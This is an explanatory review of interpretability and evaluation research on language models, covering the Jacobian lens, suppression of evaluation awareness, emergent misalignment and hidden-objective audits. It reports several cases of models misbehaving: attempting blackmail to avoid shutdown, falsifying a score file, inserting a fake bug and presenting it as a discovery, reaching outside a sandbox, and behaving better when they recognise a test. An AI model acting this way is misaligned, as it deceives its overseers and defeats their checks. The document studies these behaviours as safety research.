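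A Jacobian is a table of slopes that record how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose that raising one activation by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, with an average of 2. If that activation has a value of 4 in a new text, it adds 8 to the lens's score for "spider", before rescaling. The actual method averages over a thousand texts and over all later positions:

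J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for t′ ≥ t.

Here h_t is the activation vector at position t in the layer being studied, and h_final,t′ is the vector in the last layer at the same or a later position. To read an activation vector, the researchers multiply it by J and convert the result into scores for the vocabulary, as the model does with its last layer. This produces a ranked list of words. The researchers average the slopes over many texts because the slopes for one text would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with effects specific to that text.

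Each vocabulary token has its own direction in the activations. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the activations' variance. Gurnee and colleagues call this small part the J-space and compare it to a global workspace. In global workspace theory, the brain makes a little of its information available to many processes while most of its work goes on separately.

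The researchers can also use the lens to edit activations. If an activation vector has a component of 5 along the direction for "spider" and 1 along the direction for "ant", they swap the two values and leave everything else unchanged.

### Report, control and reuse

Gurnee and colleagues first tested whether the J-space affects what Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and swapping the directions for soccer and rugby made the model answer "Rugby". Some success is expected, because the method selects directions that make the model say particular words. Answers to questions that never mention the swapped word are a better test.

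In one test, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals had its effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers did, which suggests that the model first used the animal to work out the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" worked only because it already contained some of the direction for "8".

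The researchers also obtained patterns for the same concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over suitable prompts. They split each pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped each part separately.

| What researchers swapped | New item reaches the model's top five answers when it names its choice | Two-step answer changes as expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
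| J-space part of the averaged pattern | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The remainder contained most of each pattern's variance but had much less effect. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, the remainder's success rates fell to zero and 6%. Most of its effect therefore came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

The same kind of swap showed that the model had planned a rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending had influenced the words leading up to it. The samples in the topic-choice experiment could not establish this influence.

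To test control, the researchers applied the lens to a copying task like Lindsey's with "aquariums". When the model was told to think about citrus fruits, "orange" appeared in the lens. When it was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared at middle layers and "seven" at later ones. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when told to concentrate on it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned. The evidence for control is weakened by the fact that merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it.

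In the clearest version of the third test, the researchers applied the same France-to-China swap while the model completed sentences about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answers for China. They then tried 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The answer for the swapped-in concept came first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Failures were concentrated among concepts that had been only weakly active in the lens, so the model may have represented these in some other form.

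### Counting without number words

Two further experiments tested which tasks use the J-space. In the first, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, even though the model did not rely on the word to continue the passage. Reading a word with the lens therefore can't show whether the model is relying on it.

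The second experiment returned to line breaks, which Claude predicts by tracking the number of characters in the current line as a position on a helical curve. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, no number words appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number words appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed this to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from F to S. The swap did not change where the model put its line breaks.

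The model uses the character count in all three tasks, but in at least two forms. A number-word representation passes the third test for the two questions but not for line breaks. The line-break mechanism still represents the count, since breaking lines in the right place requires it, but an evaluator who used only the lens while the model was writing would miss this representation.

### Removing the workspace

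The researchers next removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for any words among the ten most likely next tokens, so that they would not simply be blocking the answer. The model remained fluent, and most of its predictions on ordinary text changed little. But removing the directions across the widest range of layers reduced its accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero.

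The damage varied widely across 14 tasks. The model still did well at multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, judging grammar and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse at analogies, translation, summaries, decoding ciphers and writing sonnets, where its scores fell below those of the unedited Haiku 4.5. Its scores on school mathematics fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing out the reasoning puts intermediate results in the text, so the model doesn't need to hold them in the workspace.

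They describe the division as one between automatic and flexible tasks. The format of the answers may explain part of it, because the tasks on which performance held up mostly let the model choose from fixed options or copy words from a passage, while the tasks on which it dropped required the model to produce new words. Leaving the ten most likely next tokens alone protects the next word but not necessarily later words in the answer. However, the experiment with the Spanish passage shows that the model can write new text without relying on one particular J-space concept, although that edit was much smaller.

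Removing a smaller part of the workspace also made the model describe its "experience" in flatter, more mechanical language, and had the same effect on its description of a person waiting anxiously for a phone call. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid descriptions of experience in general, and the change is not evidence that the model has experiences of its own.

### Concepts without roles

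The lens produces a list of words, which can leave out who is doing what to whom. A model scheming to mislead its user involves the same concepts as a user scheming to mislead the model, but a safety monitor would need to distinguish them. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the J-space contains this information in three open models. They wrote sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying who acted on whom, which person came first and the grammatical construction. They trained linear probes to identify each person's role from the activations at the end of the sentence. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

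| What the probe read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All activations | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Activations with the J-space part removed | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| Random part with the same number of dimensions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |

Probes read the roles no better from the J-space than from a random part of the activations of the same size, even when the probes were more flexible. The roles were almost fully readable elsewhere in the activations, which fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that models represent them. On this evidence, a monitor based on the lens could detect that a model was representing deception without identifying who was deceiving whom.

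The editing results are harder to interpret. Dawlah and colleagues pushed the activations along directions associated with each role. In two of the models, this shifted the answers to questions about who did what, but not in the way expected if the edits had changed the model's understanding of the roles. Pushing along a direction for someone not in the sentence had about as much effect. To check their method, the researchers also swapped "doctor" for "nurse", as Gurnee and colleagues had swapped France for China in Claude. This barely changed the output in any of the three models. The role edits may therefore have been too weak, possibly because they changed a single layer, whereas the swaps in Claude covered a range of layers.

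They also removed the ten most active lens directions at the word for one of the people. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, this lowered accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while the model could still mostly identify which people were in the sentence. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The J-space therefore contributed to how this model handled roles, but the researchers found no damage specific to roles in the other two models. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only one with post-training, and it is larger than the other Gemma model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of post-training and size. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence, where the probes had found almost no role information in the J-space, made almost no difference in any of the three models.

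## Internal states that change how models behave in safety tests

Finding a worrying word in a model's activations is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. Researchers get stronger evidence by editing the representation and checking whether harmful behaviour changes. They have done this most often with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

The effects of such edits have two rival explanations. On the prediction account, a model identifies the kind of text it is given and continues it accordingly, so it treats a scene that reads as fiction differently from one that reads as real. On the agency account, the model has aims or standards of its own and behaves differently when it thinks its actions have no real consequences or that somebody is watching.

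### Suppressing "fake" and "fictional"

The clearest experiment is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's emails. It learns that an executive who intends to decommission it that day is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues read the model's activations with the Jacobian lens. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown, and "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" just before it replied. But "fake" and "fictional" had also appeared early in the prompt.

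To test whether this recognition affected the reply, the researchers chose 28 tokens related to testing and pretence, such as "fake", "simulation" and "benchmark". They removed the corresponding directions from the activations at every token position, across the middle layers where the lens works best. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the edit.

| | Unedited | Directions removed |
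| --- | --- | --- |
| Model states in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

If the edit had no effect and the 13 attempts fell at random among the 360 runs, the chance that all 13 would be in the edited half is about 1 in 10,000. Runs of the same prompt may resemble one another, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. In most of the edited runs, the model refused on ethical grounds without mentioning a test, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

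The prediction account explains this result easily. Suppose a predictor continues the scene with blackmail 8% of the time if it takes the scene to be real, and never if it takes it to be a test. Then

P(blackmail) = 0.08 × P(real).

If the predictor assigns a 99% probability to the scene being a test, it writes blackmail in 0.08% of runs, so 180 runs will probably contain none. An edit that removes the signs of a test raises the rate towards 8%. But the same equation describes an agent that would resort to blackmail 8% of the time and restrains itself when it suspects a test, so the experiment can't distinguish the predictor from the agent.

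The prediction account also doesn't determine in advance whether the edit should increase or decrease blackmail. AIs that turn on people are common in fiction, so a model that read the scene as fiction might be expected to write more blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 wrote less. A defender can reply that post-training taught the model how the Assistant responds to a test of its ethics. That is plausible, but with that addition the account could have explained the opposite result too.

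### Muted words or a damaged model

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers a more mundane explanation in his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Removing the direction for a word may only stop the model from writing that word. If the model hasn't written "this is a test" in its reasoning, it can't read those words back and may continue as if the scene were real. He still expects some effect beyond this, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail even when it did not mention a test.

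The unedited model's output did not mention a test in about 52 of 180 runs (29%), and none of those runs led to blackmail. If not mentioning a test were all that mattered, about 7% of them should have led to blackmail, as in the edited runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. However, the 52 runs were not a random sample. The model may not have mentioned a test because it had already found another reason to refuse.

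The edit might also have damaged the model in a way that looks like a loss of restraint. The 28 listed tokens include "experiment" and fragments such as "fals" and "hypoth". A model may need the directions for these tokens to doubt a claim or to think through what would happen if it sent a threatening email. A model that reasons badly about consequences could attempt blackmail whether or not it believed it was being tested.

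The obvious control is to remove 28 unrelated directions with an edit of the same size. Gurnee and colleagues compare the blackmail runs with unedited ones but describe no such control. They do use one in another experiment, where a sentence hinted at France and the model had to name a different country. Removing the "France" direction in the earlier middle layers made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often. An equally large edit to another concept of the same kind had a smaller effect. A similar comparison for blackmail would show how many of the 13 attempts were due to the loss of test awareness.

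The edit probably didn't severely damage the model, because it still gave coherent ethical reasons for refusing. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was linked to the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When they suppressed it, the model called the blackmail scene a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50. This supports the claim that such features contribute to stated suspicion, but these counts don't measure how often the model chose blackmail.

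### When "fictional" means a test

Gurnee and colleagues also built a rough awareness score for Claude Opus 4.6. The score is the strength of "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens minus the average strength of 100 unrelated words, such as "guitar". When they rewrote prompts from 11 test suites to read like real use, the score fell on all 11, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. The score therefore follows cues in the text, as expected under the prediction account.

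The score only partly separates tests from real use. Of 16 test suites, 12 scored higher than real coding sessions and 10 scored higher than ordinary chats. The blackmail suite was among the highest, two to three points above real use. Suppressing awareness of being tested may therefore matter less in tests that look more realistic.

"Fictional" can also be active without any suspicion of a test. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to play a character such as a demon or a poet, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high in the lens at the start of its turn. Neither word ranked high when it played its usual self, or in the base model on the same transcripts. Post-training seems to have taught the model to mark departures from the Assistant's normal behaviour. The blackmail experiment may have removed this marking, among other things, and a model that no longer marks a reply as out of character might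 be more likely to write it.

### Developers' tests on later models

Developers publish test results for a new model in a system card. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of the blackmail suite and two related suites, in which the model could attempt murder or frame somebody for a financial crime. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model had often written that it was in a test, and the company suspected that it recognised the other tests without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

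For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic went further and inhibited the model's representations of evaluation awareness during automated audits, in which one model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. A passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6* reports modest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and limited effects on other evaluations. The tests that Anthropic reran with awareness inhibited included ones for deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology, so the edit does not seem to have made the model generally worse.

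Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than its test results suggest. Or asking "is this a test?" may help the model spot misuse, in which case it would also ask this when dealing with a real criminal, and the edit removed a useful skill. Under the second explanation, the edit damaged the model in a way that looks like a hidden tendency. thezvi says it should not be very hard to test which explanation is right. He also notes that the edit reduced what the model said about being tested, but in some conditions had little effect on its unstated awareness of being tested.

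hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarises similar experiments from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing directions for test awareness, for sensitivity to monitoring and for faking good behaviour again increased cooperation with misuse. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and the edited model still misbehaved less than unedited Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The summary also describes a comparison of six edits in which more evaluation awareness generally went with more misaligned behaviour. That is the reverse of what one would expect if awareness only held misbehaviour back, although an edit can change both for unrelated reasons. For Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, suppressing awareness raised deception more sharply than in any earlier model. The size and kind of the effect therefore vary a good deal, even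 among models from one company.

The latest card, published with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, measures how often awareness of a test seems to affect what the model does. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a separate test with more than 1,800 scenarios. Anthropic put the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted computer environment, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it.

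| Model | Audits in which awareness shaped a choice | Sandbox scenarios in which it reached outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

The two columns come from different tests, so comparing them can't settle how much awareness contributed to the models' behavior. Mythos 5.2 has the highest awareness rate of the three and is the best behaved, which fits the idea that awareness improves behavior. The other two models fit it less well, because their awareness rates are almost the same but Mythos 5.1 reached outside the sandbox six times as often as Opus 5.5.

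cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. Without one, the 43% is hard to use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of its audits, and never in the 43% where awareness shaped its choice. Its rate in the remaining 57% is then 2/57, or 3.5%. If it would have behaved equally badly in the suspicious cases had it not noticed the test, its true rate is 3.5%. If it would have behaved well in them anyway, the true rate is 2%, and if the suspicious cases were also the most tempting ones, it could be much higher than either.

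### "Manipulation" in a results file

During testing before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead of the system. As it wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In the sentence where it decided to make the change, the lens showed "realistic", which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model was choosing numbers to look plausible.

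This is evidence that the network represented what it was doing as manipulation and had not simply misunderstood the task. It is weaker evidence than the blackmail result because the researchers did not remove the "manipulation" representation to see whether the model would still edit the file. The representation might have guided the deception, described it without influencing it, or even made the model slightly more likely to stop.

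Other audits of Opus 4.6 produced similar readings. After failing to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model switched to this plan and "fake" on the word "add", before its own text mentioned deception. When the model had a second agent approve its action and then treated the approval as a person's, the lens showed "fake" and "fraud". Anthropic has since described other agents altering records and hiding changes to code.

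A good predictor would represent these things too. When an accountant in a novel changes the figures, a reader thinks "fraud" before the author uses the word, which helps them guess what comes next. So the readings do not show that the model had a motive for manipulating the file. They also come from cases that researchers selected because the model had behaved badly. Nanda expects many false positives if people use the lens to search for deception.

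An internal objection can also be present without changing what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 choices with no obvious right answer, such as between better animal welfare and cheaper food, and prefilled its less-preferred option. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, much more strongly than in the base model. Yet the model argued for the prefilled option in 88% of cases and stopped in another 11%, so an evaluator who took "BUT" as a sign that the model would change course would almost always have been wrong.

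### Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave malicious answers to roughly 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity.

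A control experiment supports the persona selection model's explanation, that a language model treats such examples as evidence about the Assistant's character. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The resulting model did not become broadly malicious. If training had merely strengthened a habit of producing harmful output, both versions should have had similar effects. The persona selection model explains the difference better, since helping a teacher and secretly harming a customer suggest different characters.

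In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers found part of the mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning of this kind. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made them less malicious.

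Random damage from the edit can't easily explain both results, because it might make a well-behaved model worse but shouldn't also make a badly behaved one better. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour, which suggests that the original training had mostly changed which character the model wrote, without erasing what it had learned about being helpful.

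Later work suggests that different kinds of narrow training lead to much the same internal change. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction from one misbehaving version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing that direction also reduced misbehaviour in versions fine-tuned on other data.

The same pattern can arise when training resembles how companies train their models. MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained a model on invented documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. It also became misaligned in ways the training had not targeted. Safety training fixed its behaviour in chats but not in longer coding tasks.

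Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to each stage of this model on 40 ordinary coding requests. For a request to write a credit card number checker, they made the reply begin with "I" and read the activations at that word. The lens produced "code" and "request" for the model without the special training, and words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" for all three later stages. The signal was present after training on the documents, grew when the model learned to cheat, and shrank but did not disappear after safety training.

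The signal appeared before any reinforcement learning, when the model had only read about cheating, which favours the prediction account. The next stage is harder to interpret, because reinforcement learning may have strengthened the same character or given the network an aim of its own that it describes with the same words. To tell these apart, researchers would need to remove the cheating character with an edit and check whether the model still cheats when cheating is rewarded. The lens readings involved no edit, so they don't even show that the deception words cause the cheating. Nanda was not particularly impressed by this result, because he suspects that emergent misalignment has an obvious direction in the activations and is easy to detect.

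### An audit of a model with a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden objective for others to find. They trained it on documents claiming that the reward models used in RLHF have certain fixed biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to satisfy some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also satisfied biases that were described in the documents but never rewarded in training. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a set of separate habits.

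Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. Internal tools and searches of the training data both helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Conversation alone can reveal that a model puts chocolate in banana bread and recommends bottled water, but it is much harder to tell from these oddities that they share a cause.

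Gurnee and colleagues detected that cause with the lens. When they read the same model's activations at the start of its replies, they found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words across three kinds of prompt: questions about the model itself, requests that touched on one of the biases, and neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version trained without the hidden aim. An older technique, which converts the activations directly into words without correcting for later layers, found neither word in the model that had the aim.

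A predictor doesn't need to represent "reward" to work out that 17 times 23 is 391, so the strictest form of the prediction account can't easily explain why "reward" was among the top words. But the top words also included "assistant" and "bot". The network may have been representing the character that was about to speak, along with its best-known trait, much as an author might keep in mind that a character is greedy while writing him a line about the weather. On the agency account, "reward" is there because the network is pursuing reward. The two accounts differ on what should happen outside the Assistant's turns. An aim that belongs to the character should disappear when the network writes as somebody else, while one that belongs to the network should affect other characters too, as Claude's preferences affected the coin flip in a user's message.

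The researchers knew which two words to count, but an auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice them among 25 words, most of them unremarkable. Nanda calls the result very impressive as a source of hypotheses, but warns that this kind of special training tends to make a model think constantly about its narrow subject. A real hidden aim, acquired gradually while the model learned many other things, might produce a weaker signal.

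Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an automated investigator could use the lens. They gave it six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had been thinking, and an AI judge scored each answer out of 10. On four transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the lens as with natural-language autoencoders, which translate activations into full sentences. In one of the other two, the model saw that even numbers earned a reward, then answered 42 when asked for a random odd number. The investigator scored 4.5 with the lens and 10 with the autoencoders, because the lens's words "reward" and "rejection" did not establish what the model had concluded. The test favours the autoencoders, however, because the researchers had used their sentences to decide which claims were true.

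### Training what a model would say if asked

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues improved Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour through training, then tried to undo the change by editing. They interrupted the model partway through tasks with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it to answer with a short reflection based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They trained it only on the reflections, not on the tasks.

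They then tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, it summarised a long transcript in which an agent had invented a software bug. In the other, it played a professional with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks. The researchers also removed directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training. Scores run from 0 for full honesty to 1 for open deception.

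| Test | Original | Original, edited | Trained | Trained, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting the invented bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Following deceptive instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the edit removed most of the improvement and left the original model's score unchanged. General damage would probably have changed both models' scores, so this test gives better evidence than the blackmail experiment that the edit removed something specific. In the second test, the edit raised deception by 0.18 in the trained model but also by 0.10 in the original model, so only part of the 0.18 rise can be attributed to what training had added.

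Both accounts can explain why the training worked. A model may write a more honest Assistant after learning how an honest one reflects, and it may also acquire honest standards of its own. Neither account alone predicts the result of the edit, which depends on how the network produces its honest replies.

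## What a safety assessment should examine

The argument for testing behaviour alone is that a language model can harm people only through its outputs. Activations that never change a word or a command have no effect outside the computer. The model's conditional distribution and its deployment (the sampler, tools, memory and filters around it) together determine how likely each output is for any input. Someone who knew both completely, and knew what users would type, could work out how often the system would do harm without reading the activations.

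All of this is true even of a model that plans or has aims of its own. But evaluators see perhaps a few thousand of a model's replies and must infer the distribution of the rest. The practical question is whether evidence from inside the model improves that inference.

### A thousand clean tests

Suppose a model takes 1,000 independent tests and passes them all. If it fails each test with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.003. Evaluators can therefore conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A product that handles ten million conversations a day could still fail in up to about 30,000 of them.

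The conclusion also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Suppose instead that it recognises 95% of tests and never fails those, but fails 2% of the time on the other tests and in real use. Its chance of failing any one test is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so its chance of passing all 1,000 is 0.999^1000 ≈ 37%, even though its real failure rate is nearly seven times the limit that the evaluators inferred.

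| Share of tests the model recognises | Failure rate in tests | Chance of passing all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | About 2 in a billion |
| 50% | 1% | 0.00004 |
| 80% | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.82 |

Running more tests helps, but the number needed rises steeply as the model recognises a larger share of them as tests. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, evaluators need about 150 tests if the model recognises none of them, 3,000 if it recognises 95% and 15,000 if it recognises 99%.

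The 95% and the 2% are invented. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, that the unrecognised ones are as tempting as real situations, and that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If it mistook half of its real conversations for tests, its real failure rate would be 1%. A model might also behave worse when it suspects a test, in which case the tests would overstate the danger. Experiments that suppress evaluation awareness show that this awareness can change behaviour, but they don't provide either figure for any deployed model.

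A reliable probe for evaluation awareness would help even if it never detected anything dangerous. It would identify about 950 of the 1,000 tests as ones the model had recognised as tests. The evaluators could set those aside and use the remaining 50, which support only the claim that the failure rate is below 5.8%. This claim is true in this example, though much weaker than the claim that the rate is below 0.3%.

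Tests built from records of real conversations work well for situations that have already occurred, and a defender of the deflationary view can argue that evaluators who use them don't need a probe. They work less well for rare situations, such as an agent finding the password to its own monitoring system. Replaying an old conversation with a new model also requires prefilling the earlier Assistant turns, which some models detect.

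### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Even an agent that never recognises a test can be unpredictable. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that always chooses the decision with the highest expected payoff according to its own world model (its picture of what causes what). They call the agent grounded in an environment if its expectations about the effects of every decision match what happens there. Observers see the circumstances, decisions and results in that environment, but not the world model, and want to predict what the agent will do after something changes.

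In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned their effects exactly. Patients fall into five equally common types. The records show each patient's blood pressure (level 0 or 1), treatment and result, but not their type. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The table compares two world models the AI might have.

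| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Recovers in the records | Recovers at level 1, first world model | Recovers at level 1, second world model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Only with B | Only with B | Only with B |
| 2 | 0 | Only with B | Never | Only with A |
| 3 | 0 | Only with A | Only with B | Only with A |
| 4 | 1 | Always | Always | Always |
| 5 | 0 | Never | Only with B | Only with A |

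Both world models fit the records perfectly. But with the second drug, an AI with the first model predicts that B will cure four fifths of patients and A one fifth, so it prescribes B. With the second model, it predicts two fifths for B and four fifths for A, so it prescribes A. Watching the AI treat any number of the original patients would not show which drug it will prescribe in this case.

The observers can still work out limits, because the results carry over for the two fifths of patients who are at level 1 anyway. The records don't constrain what the AI expects for the other three fifths. In the worst case for B, it expects all of them to recover with A and none with B. B then cures 2/5 and A cures 1/5 + 3/5 = 4/5, so B's cure rate minus A's is −0.4. In the best case for B, it expects the reverse, and the difference is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Since the range includes zero, the observers can't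 rule out either treatment.

They could if most patients had been at level 1 from the start. Suppose nine tenths were, and B cured 80% of them while A cured 50%. B would then cure at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all patients. A would cure at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55%, even if it cured everybody in the remaining tenth, so the AI would not choose A. Past behaviour therefore predicts an agent's choices well when the new situation resembles common ones in the records, and observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible choices further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can't rule out any decision if the AI learns that part of its environment has changed and the observers don't know how.

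The theorems require the agent to act as if it had a well-defined causal model and maximised a payoff that observers can measure, and they require records of every decision. These conditions are demanding, and relaxing them mostly makes prediction harder. If the agent's beliefs may be wrong by up to 0.1 on the paper's measure, the lowest possible difference in the medical example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the agent pursues its own idea of health, which is guaranteed only to agree with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a recovery, the lowest possible difference is −0.64. A language model probably meets none of the conditions exactly, so the theorems are better evidence about the kind of inference that fails than about any particular chatbot.

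Bellot and colleagues hope their results will support work on designing and inferring the world models of AI systems. The theorems don't show that anyone can read such a model from a network's activations. They also don't rule out testing the agent directly, by putting it in the new situation and watching what it does. For the medical AI, this takes one experiment with the second drug. Such a test is much harder when the new situation would be dangerous to create, or when the agent can tell the test from the real situation.

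### Advice for people who use predictors

If a model is only a predictor, the main safety question is what it predicts. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The camera stands for the whole process by which events in the world lead to text and that text enters a training corpus. In this comparison, a prompt fixes some words the camera has already recorded, and the model predicts what comes next based on what sort of world would produce them.

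A prompt can specify how a document looks, but not whether its contents are true. When researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. When they labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The second prompt produced a more ambitious document, but this doesn't show whether the model was making its best attempt at a solution.

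Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to have a predictor predict an AI system, including itself, because the predicted system may be dangerous. They recommend having it predict people who do difficult work in a world without advanced AI. This is harder than it sounds, because a request for unusually good work can itself suggest an AI author. Suppose AIs write 1% of all documents, and one in 100 of theirs contains a brilliant proof of a kind found in only one human document in a million. Given such a proof, a good predictor should think an AI wrote it with probability

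0.01 × 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.99.

The date in a prompt matters for a similar reason. If the prompt is dated 2050, the model has to predict text from a world that may contain many powerful AIs. But if it is dated today and contains an astonishing discovery, the discovery is so unlikely that the model may favor a strange explanation, such as an AI that has deceived everybody. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on text labelled with its real date and web address, so that users can specify the source more precisely. They don't conclude whether a present or future date is safer.

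Today's chatbots depart from the central recommendation by design, since post-training makes them write as an AI character. Under the persona selection model, the same concern is a practical one, because a character called an AI can inherit traits from stories about AIs.

This advice starts from the premise that language models are predictors, but it doesn't support the deflationary view. Hubinger and colleagues list other things a network trained to predict might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and a deceptive agent that seeks power. They argue that knowing only that a model was trained on prediction isn't enough to use it safely, because it could do anything on unfamiliar inputs. They think pretraining is unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and they look to interpretability to help resolve the remaining doubt. Anyone relying on a model being a predictor therefore has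 to check that it is one.

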